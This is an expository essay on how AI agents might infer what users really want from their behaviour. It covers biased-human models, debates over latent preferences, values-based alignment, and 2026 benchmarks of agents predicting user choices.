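One approach is to assume that people have particular biases and have the software estimate how strong they are. In Evans and colleagues' simulations, people walk through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. One walker takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, which passes a donut shop, and ends up in the donut shop. Another takes a longer path that avoids it. The software considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs and degrees of present bias, and calculates how likely the observed walk would be under each. If the second walker knows which places are open, her detour makes little sense unless she prefers the cafe and expects the donuts to tempt her. The owner's purchases of small bags are similar evidence.

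In another simulation, the walker chose donuts on two of three outings, and the software still gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version that did not account for present bias inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as a random error.

A probability of 0.59 isn't much better than a coin toss, so an agent shouldn't cancel someone's donuts because of it. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the walks, and they too favored explanations based on temptation, although they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the cafe. The software's conclusions somewhat resemble people's, but both could rest on the same wrong assumption. The software can also find only the biases that its designers included. A program that allowed for temptation but not for bad forecasts would never produce the first reading of the pantry's log.

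*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries to avoid choosing the biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe it as training a model of how people plan, either on examples where the goal is known or by starting with a nearly rational planner and adjusting it to fit what people do. Suppose a user asks her agent for the cheapest direct flight, then confirms a more expensive one that the airline's website had preselected. Because the agent knows her goal, it can learn something about how she responds to defaults.

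People may not make the same errors in different settings. Someone who accepts defaults when booking flights may be careful about food, or the other way around. In this case, the agent also had the goal only because the user had stated it, so it was no longer relying on behavior alone.

A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a hole that has a reward on either side. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the reward she likes better. But an observer who didn't know she was an optimist might misread her path.

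Other kinds of data can also help. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some behavior is more automatic than others. Clicking on an article takes almost no thought, while reading to the end takes more. If people often click on something but rarely finish it, a company should give their clicks less weight. Search companies made a similar correction after eye-tracking studies showed that people tend to click the top results partly because they are at the top. The correction improved their rankings, though the companies had no complete theory of what users want.

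Relying on the most deliberate behavior in a log has limits, because even that behavior may be partly automatic. Kleinberg and colleagues say that estimating what people would do if they deliberated even more requires a psychological model, and that few existing models are precise enough.

The pantry would get its most useful data from a situation where the two readings predict different behavior. For example, it could show the owner how many chips she bought each Saturday and how soon they were gone. She would then probably buy more if she had been underestimating how many she wanted, and keep buying two small bags if she had been limiting herself. Her choice that Saturday could be more informative than a year of data showing only that she finished the chips.

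### When the model is slightly wrong

All of these approaches use a simplified model of how people behave. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a person's behavior can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards are wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors about what the person wants.

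*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that many models are fragile in two particular ways. One is that the learner may be wrong about how much the person discounts the future. Suppose a man turns down a treat worth $1 to him because of harm it would do in 40 years, and he finds the decision very close. If he discounts the future by 5% a year, the harm must be worth about

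*1.05⁴⁰ ≈ $7.04*

If he discounts it by 3%, the figure is about $3.26. An error of two percentage points more than doubles the estimate, and his refusal would look the same with either discount.

The learner may also be wrong about what the person expects her actions to lead to. Many London commuters apparently hadn't found their best route before the 2014 strike. A learner that assumed they knew all the travel times would have concluded that they preferred the slower journey.

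These results show how badly inference can go wrong, but they don't measure how badly it usually does. The Google Maps project also used a simplified model of travelers, and its recommendations still improved. But Google could measure the quality of a route, whereas a shopping agent has no comparable way to measure whether its user is better off with large bags of chips.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a more realistic user, who is still working out how to get what she wants. An observer who assumes only that her mistakes become negligible on average over time can learn from her behavior which action she prefers in each situation, but generally nothing else about her preferences. An agent might learn that she wants coffee A without learning whether she would rather have coffee B or tea when A is sold out. Learning more requires a stronger assumption, for instance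 that the better an option is, the more likely she is to choose it, as in the Boltzmann model. The paper concludes that this assumption doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning.

Developers who train AI models on people's ratings of their answers can set the software to trust people less in situations that tend to produce biased ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also discards good ratings from people who avoided the bias. An agent that ignored everything its user did after nine in the evening would make the same mistake, because it would disregard the milk she sensibly ordered at ten along with the chips.

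### Experiments on the user

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that in one simple case no amount of observation can reveal a bias. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes satisfy her, and learns from the results. The observer sees what she chooses but not how satisfied she is.

Suppose a coffee is good 40% of the time, but she remembers half of the bad cups as good ones. Her impression is that it is good

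*0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.7*

or 70% of the time. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose coffee really is good 70% of the time, provided that both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. An observer who has to guess from their choices which of them is biased can do no better than chance.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on that option, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, keeps choosing it. If she was confident enough to begin with, the observer can distinguish the two kinds of user with any desired reliability by making the run of failures longer. The test works because confirmation bias depends on what the user believes, and it can fail for a fixed bias like the one in the coffee example. Biechy and colleagues leave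 open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

A shopping agent shouldn't ruin its user's coffee to find out how she reacts. A gentler version of the test never overrides her choices, but it still tampers with what she gets from them. A better experiment would be one she agrees to, such as a blind tasting of her usual coffee against a cheaper one. If she prefers the cheaper coffee but goes back to ordering her usual brand, that would show that taste doesn't explain her loyalty. It wouldn't show whether she is making a mistake or enjoys the brand itself, as some people who buy Coke do.

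## Whether a settled preference lies beneath behavior

When a user's blind tasting and her usual order point to different coffees, most methods of correcting for bias assume that she really wants one of them and that the agent only has to find out which. They attribute to her a latent preference, a stable ranking that lies behind her behavior and that mistakes and the framing of choices distort. The third premise depends on this assumption, because removing mistakes from a record helps only if a ranking remains afterward.

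### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that for many choices people have no settled ranking of the options. One of their examples is a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The late-afternoon group was more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger draws attention to whatever would satisfy it, which explains the difference but doesn't establish whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice.

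An analyst needs a standard to call the Mars bar a mistake. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* popularized steering people by changing how options are presented. Their standard is what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

If people's ideal choices are the standard for deciding how to present options, those choices can't depend on how the options are presented. In Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter, and the director must decide where to put the cake and the fruit. If the customers' ideal choices also changed with the display, she couldn't use them to decide how to arrange it.

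The standard also has to be the customer's own, since Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off as judged by themselves. That standard is easy to apply when someone buys the same electricity on a more expensive tariff, because everyone agrees that paying less is better. But prices don't determine whether an apple is better than a Mars bar, so the person choosing has to rank them.

Together, these requirements imply that everyone could reason their way to a complete ranking of their own, unaffected by the display or the time of day. Infante and colleagues call whatever does this reasoning the inner rational agent. They picture it inside a psychological shell that gives it poor information and fails to carry out its decisions. Correcting for bias then means working out what the inner agent would have done with a better shell.

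They find no support for this picture in psychology. Some psychologists divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, reflective ones, but that division doesn't make the slow ones an inner agent. The automatic processes evolved first, and reflection probably developed to help them with hard problems, so there is no reason to assume that reflection can produce a complete ranking of snacks by itself.

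Even a perfect reasoner may not have a complete ranking of the options. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is in front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that nothing he knows settles how to weigh health against enjoyment. Like Joe, he feels drawn to the dish in front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning if he takes it. He could also invent a ranking and stick to it, but the cafeteria director would learn nothing about Joe from that.

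The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the people Infante and colleagues criticize, replied that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar, and regrets it every time. Hausman thinks she clearly wouldn't binge if she were fully rational, however her mind works. In their response, *On the Econ within*, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack, but they don't accept his defense.

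*The Econ within or the Econ above* develops Hausman's side. It takes a person's corrected preferences to be those she would have if her beliefs, desires and intentions were rationally coherent, whatever mental process produced them. This avoids the psychological objection, and it works for the sugar binges because the woman's concern for her health and her regret both count against them. It helps less with Joe, whose other attitudes may fit equally well with preferring cake or preferring fruit. The pantry's owner is more like this woman than like Joe, because the owner had a policy of buying small bags and knew why.

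### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Joe's choices look inconsistent, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003) that choices can look orderly even when they start from something arbitrary. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. The students wrote the last two digits of their Social Security numbers as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some answers led to real purchases.

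Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. In another experiment, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises.

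An agent that saw only one student's answers could fit a sensible ranking to them, but it could not tell that her dollar amounts partly reflected her Social Security number. A consistent record is therefore weak evidence that a person had settled values before anyone asked.

The effect may usually be much smaller. When Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tried the same manipulation with common market goods, they found very weak anchoring. Even in the original experiment, the anchor changed the prices people would pay but not which item they valued more when the comparison was obvious. An agent might reasonably conclude that a user wants the keyboard more than the trackball without knowing what she would pay for it.

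### Whether people stand by their inconsistencies

If people have latent preferences that their choices distort, we might expect them to correct an inconsistency once they see it. The statistician Leonard Savage did this when he found that his choices in two pairs of gambles were inconsistent. Each gamble was decided by drawing one of 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
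| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Savage did too, although this violated his own theory, which says that people should maximize expected utility. Write *u* for the utility of a prize and set the utility of nothing at zero. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 then implies

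*0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000)*

and preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 implies the reverse. The table shows why. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, and on the other tickets the two pairs are identical.

After laying the gambles out like this, Savage switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error. He could have removed the conflict equally well by keeping gamble 4 and switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2, because the theory required only that his two choices be consistent.

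Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, doubts that Savage made an error. Certainty may be worth something in itself, because it frees a person from worry, and only gamble 1 offers it. Oliver calls treating inconsistency as a mistake the "error error". In a study by Slovic and Tversky, people who had made choices like Savage's generally kept them after hearing the case for changing. Lichtenstein found the same with people who chose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. But Oliver notes that such reversals became less common in some experiments where people received financial feedback.

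He also argues that people probably intend these reversals, because they run mostly in one direction. That doesn't follow, since high Social Security numbers consistently raised the students' prices, and presumably none of the students meant their number to have any influence.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people wanted to be consistent. Participants read six rules of consistent choice and said, with money at stake, which ones they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule, or leave both as they were. Most participants had wanted to follow the rules, and many changed their choices to fit them, while fewer gave up the rule.

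This is good evidence that some inconsistencies are mistakes by people's own standards. The result may differ from the earlier ones partly because these participants had committed to a rule before they broke it. That commitment may have reminded them of something they cared about, or made them reluctant to contradict themselves in front of the researchers.

The anchoring and revision experiments seem to conflict, but both results would make sense if people often form a preference when they have to choose and then try to keep it consistent with their other choices. A participant who revised a choice may have formed her preference only while revising it. Her revised choice is still better evidence for an agent than her first one, because she made it knowing that her choices conflicted, but it doesn't show that she had wanted that lottery all along.

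### Judging by opportunity

Robert Sugden, a critic of the idea of an inner rational agent, proposes ranking sets of options rather than the things people choose from them. His opportunity criterion says that a person gains whenever she keeps all her previous options and gets at least one more. Her preferences don't need to be consistent, because she can choose whichever option she turns out to want. By this criterion, a cafeteria that adds fruit to a menu of cake improves things for Joe, wherever it puts the fruit.

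The pantry example is a problem for this view. The owner had deliberately kept large bags out of the house, much as many phone users limited their own screen time. Yet by this criterion she is better off when the pantry adds large bags to her shelf of small ones, because she has more options. A defender could reply that the ability to limit oneself is also an opportunity, which the pantry took away by overriding her arrangement. But then the pantry both added and removed options, and the criterion doesn't rank the two situations.

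Oliver agrees with much of this but worries about manipulation. Suppose a shopkeeper puts full-price biscuits beside discounted ones of the same brand because the comparison helps sell the discounted ones. Sugden would allow psychological cues like this one, though he would prohibit deceiving customers or obstructing their dealings with other sellers. Oliver thinks governments may sometimes regulate such cues, case by case and after public debate. An agent that took payment from a shop to list its products first would raise the same issue, even if the user could scroll down to the rest.

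### Thoma's defense of judging by choices

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that the failure of latent preferences doesn't require a step as radical as Sugden's proposal. She first strengthens the case against latent preferences. If they are actual states of mind, anyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their better judgment, which is implausible for the people who chose gambles 1 and 4. If they are only what a person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with that person. For example, someone might have no wish to read if they already knew everything ever published, but that is no reason to take away their books now.

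Thoma proposes judging a person's welfare by her direct desires, meaning what she wants for its own sake, such as tasty food or good health. The person works out a preference between cake and fruit from those desires when she has to choose. She has made a mistake if she misunderstood how well an option would satisfy them. If she understood the options and still chose differently in different settings, her desires may be too vague to rank cake and fruit, in which case each choice was a reasonable way of weighing them.

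Thoma's view gives Bernheim and Rangel's rule of counting only unambiguous choices a basis that doesn't require an inner rational agent. When someone always chooses fruit over raw onions, her desires probably determine which she prefers. When her choice between fruit and cake depends on how they are displayed, her desires probably don't determine a preference, and the rule leaves the two unranked. Thoma admits that her view permits some paternalism about means, since an analyst could override a choice that would defeat the person's own ends.

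Her defense seems right about Joe, but it fits the pantry's owner less well. On this view, the owner's choices of a large bag in the evening and a small one at noon are both reasonable ways to weigh pleasure against moderation. Yet the owner wouldn't regard them as equally good expressions of what she wants.

### Knowing and accepting an influence

*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, an article in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*, proposes a value called consumer autonomy. Economists who defend consumer sovereignty take every choice as a guide to the chooser's welfare. Consumer autonomy allows this only under a condition:

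*irrelevant features that influence her choice ⊆ features she knows about*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If a shopper doesn't notice that her app has ticked brand A, and the tick influences her, her order fails the condition. Telling her about the tick fixes this, and nobody has to guess which brand she would choose without it. If she then says she is happy to go along with whatever the app ticks, this view doesn't require anyone to correct her.

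Knowing about an influence isn't enough, though, since the pantry's owner knows about hers. The article therefore also requires authenticity, meaning that the person accepts the influence. The owner doesn't accept hers. But the article has no formal model of acceptance, and deciding whether an influence is irrelevant still depends partly on the analyst's judgment.

### Endorsement

In his influential paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Two addicts could make identical purchases even though one hates wanting the drug and the other is glad to want it. Only the second endorses what he does. A person endorses a choice or habit, in this sense, when they accept it on reflection as one they want to guide their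 actions.

Frankfurt also noticed that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. To endorse a desire, a person must also want it to be the one that moves her to act.

Suppose a user tells her agent that she would rather spend her evenings reading novels than watching television. She means it and has said so for three years, but in that time she has watched television every evening and hasn't opened a novel. The agent plans her evenings and has to decide what to suggest for tonight.

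There is a case for following the ideal. If she watches television the way the unwilling addict takes the drug, three years of viewing show how strong the urge is but not whether she wants to give in to it. An agent that learned from her viewing would then strengthen the urge she is trying to resist.

The case for going by her behavior is also good because, like the shopper who plans to live on lentils, she may be describing the person she would like others to see. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a deeper objection to Frankfurt in 1975. A second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should have special authority. She could reject her wish to be a reader as easily as she rejects her wish to watch television.

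The agent shouldn't automatically follow either the user's ideal or her conduct. Like the doctor, she may enjoy the thought of being a reader without wanting it to decide what she does tonight. The pantry's owner, by contrast, acted on her ideal whenever she went shopping and gave up some chips for it. This user has never even put a book beside the sofa. The agent could offer to suggest a chapter before the first episode. If she accepts and keeps the arrangement after a few dull evenings, she probably wants the ideal to guide her. If she turns it down every time, she may still admire readers, but the agent has little reason to organize her evenings around reading. Her conduct matters as evidence of what she endorses, but it can't overrule her endorsement if she really has one.

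The agent can keep finding programs for her in the meantime, without recording that she values television more than books.

### Values instead of preferences

Some AI researchers conclude that preferences are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a preference leaves out why one option ranks above another. They propose modeling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as health and taste, then weighs those standards against one another as far as she can, and then acts. The weighing may not rank every pair of options. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good.

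Giving every option a single score would hide such a gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nonetheless accept single scores for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off, such as buying groceries. The pantry example suggests that a single score isn't always enough even there.

For assistants that help with many parts of a person's life, one proposal would replace the goal of satisfying her preferences with the standard of being a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that what she wants in one setting carries over to another, and it recognizes that her values can take priority over an immediate request. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without claiming to know which is best. The assistant would still have to learn her preferences, but it would use them as information for helping her rather than try to maximize their satisfaction.

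Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems to represent values in a more structured form than preferences, which they call thick models of value. They object that preferences put impulse, social pressure, addiction and deeply held values in the same ranking. One approach they describe defines values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely a means to something else. If a user says she is interested in healthy living, an agent built this way would ask what she cares about in it. She may want to enjoy being active and have no interest in improving her blood test results.

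This approach is attractive for the pantry because it could record that its owner cares about moderation, separately from how fast the chips disappear. But Edelman and colleagues list tastes, along with fads and addictions, among the signals that a model should keep apart from values, and much of what a shopping agent needs to know is taste. An agent that looked only for values might treat a liking for chips as noise and be as paternalistic as the pantry that won't stock them. The approach also doesn't guarantee an answer, since a person can be as unsure how to weigh two values as Joe is about cake and fruit.

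Edelman and colleagues describe such models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They leave open whether values collected this way can reliably guide an agent as users would want, and how to distinguish helping a user think from subtly manipulating her.

### When there is nothing settled to find

Suppose a user asks her agent to order lunch while she is in meetings. For months, the agent has rearranged the menu it shows her and found that she chooses soup when soup is listed first and noodles when noodles are. She never chooses the salad. The views above differ on what the agent should do.

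| View | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Latent preference | Estimate which dish she would choose without the influence of the menu, and order it |
| Infante and colleagues | Stop looking for a hidden favorite, and don't treat either dish as a mistake |
| Sugden's opportunity criterion | Keep every dish available and let her choose |
| Oliver | Let her choose, and don't arrange the menu for a restaurant's benefit |
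| Thoma | Rule out the salad, and treat soup and noodles as unranked |
| Consumer autonomy | Tell her that her orders follow the menu, and see whether she minds |
| Endorsement | Ask whether there is a way of choosing lunch that she wants to stick to |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Explain how the dishes differ, without claiming that one is best for her |
| Edelman and colleagues | Find out what she cares about in a lunch, such as staying alert in the afternoon |

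Only the first row requires her to have a hidden favorite, and it is the hardest to defend here. If she doesn't rank soup against noodles, an estimate of her "true" choice would reflect only what the designers assumed about the menu's influence.

Several of the other instructions involve asking the user something, which is difficult while she is in a meeting. For lunch, the agent can order either dish, since she has accepted both many times. If it orders the soup, it should record that the choice was arbitrary, so that it doesn't later count the order as evidence that she likes soup. If she were choosing between two health insurance plans, an arbitrary pick could cost her thousands of dollars, so the agent should wait until she can compare them herself.

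## Watching compared with asking

An agent that waits for its user to compare two health plans still has to decide whether to learn what she wants from the plans she has picked before or by asking her. The fourth premise is that her past choices are enough. In theory they aren't, because an observer can't infer what a person wants from her behavior without making assumptions about people. But a large language model has learned many such assumptions from its training text, so experiments are needed to show how well it can infer what people want from their past choices. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026.

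### Thirteen lotteries and a written instruction

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared what AI agents can learn from people's choices with what they can learn from people's instructions. The participants, American adults recruited online, each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then each wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their choices while they wrote. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. Their bonuses could depend on an agent's choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions. They didn't know that the researchers would compare the agents' predictions with their last 13 choices.

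Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted those choices for each of the 267 people in the final sample.

| What the agent received | Share of later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instruction | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

A coin toss would match half, so most of the agent's success came from knowing what people in general choose. The three-point gap between the two sources is less than half a choice out of 13, but it is statistically solid and appeared in both easy and hard problems. A standard economic model of risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75%, so the agent missed little that economists know how to extract from them.

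The agent also needed only two of the 13 choices to do as well as it did with the written instruction, provided they came from the harder problems. Two choices from easy problems brought it only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

To test whether people's attitudes to risk can be put into words, Ellis and Huang had Claude write an instruction from each person's 13 choices, under the same directions the participants had received. An agent that used Claude's version matched 73%, so words can convey most of the information. The participants' own instructions did poorly because they said too little, averaging 239 characters to Claude's 1,546. Participants used the words "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often. An instruction to go for the highest prize when the chance is good,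 for example, doesn't specify what counts as a good chance.

Claude's instructions summarized the choices, so they couldn't contain anything the choices didn't show. A person could in principle add new information, such as that she can't afford to lose money this month.

### Who gained from being watched

The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the instruction did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Much of the difference was associated with reversals like the one Savage found in his own choices between gambles. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. The two agents did about equally well for people with none. Each additional reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with the instruction and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices, leaving the latter about seven points ahead among people with four reversals.

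They suggest this is because someone who maximizes expected utility only has to describe how she feels about larger and smaller prizes. Someone whose choices don't fit that theory also has to describe how she treats probabilities, which is hard to do in a few lines. So watching helped most with the people whose choices economists find hardest to interpret, although both agents did worse for them than for everyone else.

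Participants also picked which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.133). Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who chose the instruction-based agent thought on average that it did better, but it did worse. A company that lets users switch between "learn from what I do" and "follow what I say" therefore can't assume they will choose the better setting. It could instead set aside some of each user's choices and test which source predicts them better.

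The model matters too. When the agent had both sources and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Someone who switched to another company's agent might find that it gave her instructions less weight, without having been told it would.

Lotteries involve little temptation and few reasons to lie. Ellis and Huang write that present bias and the wish to look good may make people's choices differ from their statements, and that it may then be unclear which the agent should match.

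### Habits with conditions attached

HABIT-Bench, the test by Zhang and colleagues, uses a stricter standard. A system reads an invented user's history, sometimes more than 500 sessions long, and then picks one of four actions. To choose correctly, it must work out the user's habit, where the habit applies, whether it is still current and whether the user ever accepted it.

In one case, a user hears about two ways to cut raw vegetables and puts off the decision. Forty-two sessions later he asks for the second option, diagonal slivers, and he uses it again for another dish. He also accepts cubes for a shared platter that people eat one piece at a time, and half-moons for a salad packed in advance, but says the half-moons are for that container only. Then he asks how to cut cucumber and carrot for a crudité platter.

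The correct answer is cubes. A system that picks slivers has applied his usual habit where it doesn't hold, and one that picks half-moons has treated a single exception as a rule. The finance and software tasks test for other mistakes, such as using a choice that wasn't in force on the date in question, or treating the assistant's past suggestion as the user's decision.

Guessing would score 25%. Eight memory methods, which select and organize what a model remembers, averaged between 27% and 33.61% across the four subject areas. The highest of these scores came from A-MEM with GLM-5.3-Flash. The best score with the other model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was slightly lower. Retrieving the past sessions most similar to the request did almost as well as the best memory method. Giving GLM a compressed version of the whole history did better, at 41.98%.

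The systems had trouble finding the right sessions, and they also often failed to draw the right conclusion from them. Even when the researchers gave Qwen the relevant evidence, it got only 39% to 58% right, depending on the subject. Human reviewers given similar packets of evidence, a few pages long, agreed with the intended answer almost every time in food, finance and software. In travel, they agreed about 89% of the time when they gave an answer.

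Neither model was among the strongest of 2026, and the users were synthetic. In finance and software, much of the evidence also consisted of explicit decisions scattered over several sessions, so low scores there show that the systems had trouble piecing together what a user had said rather than trouble interpreting silent behavior.

Two other tests from 2026 found similar weaknesses. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid more than 2,000 preferences in the conversations and activity logs of 56 invented users, then had agents order deliveries and book trips for them. Given the full history, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning succeeded on 46% of attempts, but only 27% of tasks were completed successfully on all four attempts. The second figure matters more to users who stop checking their agent's work.

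*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn how people like to be helped, for instance whether to confirm before acting. The four simulated users were disguised characters from *The Office* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Agents chose the user's preferred way of helping 49.6% of the time with no memory and 59.2% with a running file of notes. Three systems that searched their memory for relevant passages did no better than agents with no memory, because the passages they found mostly described past tasks and rarely how the user had wanted them done.

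The notes also led agents to apply users' preferences in the wrong setting. One user wanted to handle one task at a time in his personal life, and the agent imposed the same rule at work. When a user's wishes differed between work and home, agents with notes got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory.

### Predicting survey answers from daily logs

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JARVIS-Bench, a test built on data from real people. Forty-two people logged their meals, work, shopping, sleep and entertainment for 28 to 44 days. They also answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers then had 54 models predict the answers. The models came from 11 families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek.

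The models averaged 34.8% with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full log. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, reached 55.0% with the log. Adding a profile with the person's self-description raised the average by only another 3.5 points, though the profile may have repeated some of what was in the log. When the models also had a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2% and the best Claude model, Fable 5.1, reached 70.0%.

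About half the events in these logs were invented. The real logs were sparse, so JARVIS-Bench used language models to write additional events, some of them planted to reflect the person's survey answers. Participants checked a sample and confirmed that the result felt like a plausible stretch of their lives. Removing the invented events lowered accuracy with the full log by 2 to 11 points in the four models checked. Because the planted events follow the survey answers, people who say one thing and do another will also look more consistent in these logs than they are, which the scores can't reveal.

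The models did worst on preferences that showed up only in tiny details and on questions that spanned several areas of life. Even with the survey summary, the best score on questions spanning several areas was 67.1%, compared with 77.2% on questions about work and study. Evidence from one area doesn't easily replace evidence from another. Without the entertainment events, three GPT-5 models lost 11 to 14 points on questions about leisure.

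Participants had also marked moments when they would have liked help. In a smaller test with 15 people, ten models judged 254 moments, of which 111 were marked. The score, called F1, combines how many of the marked moments a model finds with how many of its offers are wanted. A program that offered help every single time would get

*2 × 111 / (254 + 111) ≈ 61%*

The best model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 70.5%, and several others scored about 61% or lower. The models' explanations of why the user needed help matched the user's own reason less than 40% of the time.

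### Three meanings of a correct answer

The scores of 74%, 33.61% and 55% can't be compared directly, because chance is 50% in the first test and 25% in the others, and the tests count different things as correct. They therefore don't show that agents read lotteries well and habits badly. The differences between the tests are easiest to see with two familiar users, the pantry's owner and the woman who says she would rather read novels but watches television every evening.

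| Test | What counts as correct | Pantry owner, this evening | Would-be reader, this evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang | What the person goes on to choose | The large bag, if it is in the house | Television |
| HABIT-Bench | The recorded habit, within its scope and with the user's acceptance | Small bags | Television only if she has accepted it as her usual evening |
| JARVIS-Bench | What the person says in a survey | Small bags | A novel |

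An agent could rank first on one measure and last on another. If it learned to foresee every lapse, it would excel at predicting behavior and give the pantry's owner exactly what she was trying to avoid. An agent that learned to predict survey answers might know the second user's ideals perfectly but wrongly predict what she does every evening.

Of the three tests, HABIT-Bench has the standard closest to what an agent that acts for people needs, because it includes the limits of a habit and whether the user endorses it. But the researchers invented the users and wrote down what each had accepted. With a real user, someone has to find that out, usually by asking her. None of the three tests had real people look at what an agent had done for them and say whether they were glad of it.

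### A feed ranked by clicks or by answers

On social media, watching can be compared with asking for the same people and the same posts. Feeds rank posts mostly by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies, likes and time spent. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

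The algorithm's tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24. Yet when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but its political tweets lower, by 0.18. So engagement was a tolerable guide to what users said they wanted, except on politics, where it favored tweets they wanted less.

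Milli and colleagues then reranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by that user's own answers, which made the feed less angry and less partisan. This was almost entirely because the reranking dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side, which users didn't mind, stayed about as common as before. The researchers couldn't tell whether users would have welcomed civil posts from their opponents, because each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement.

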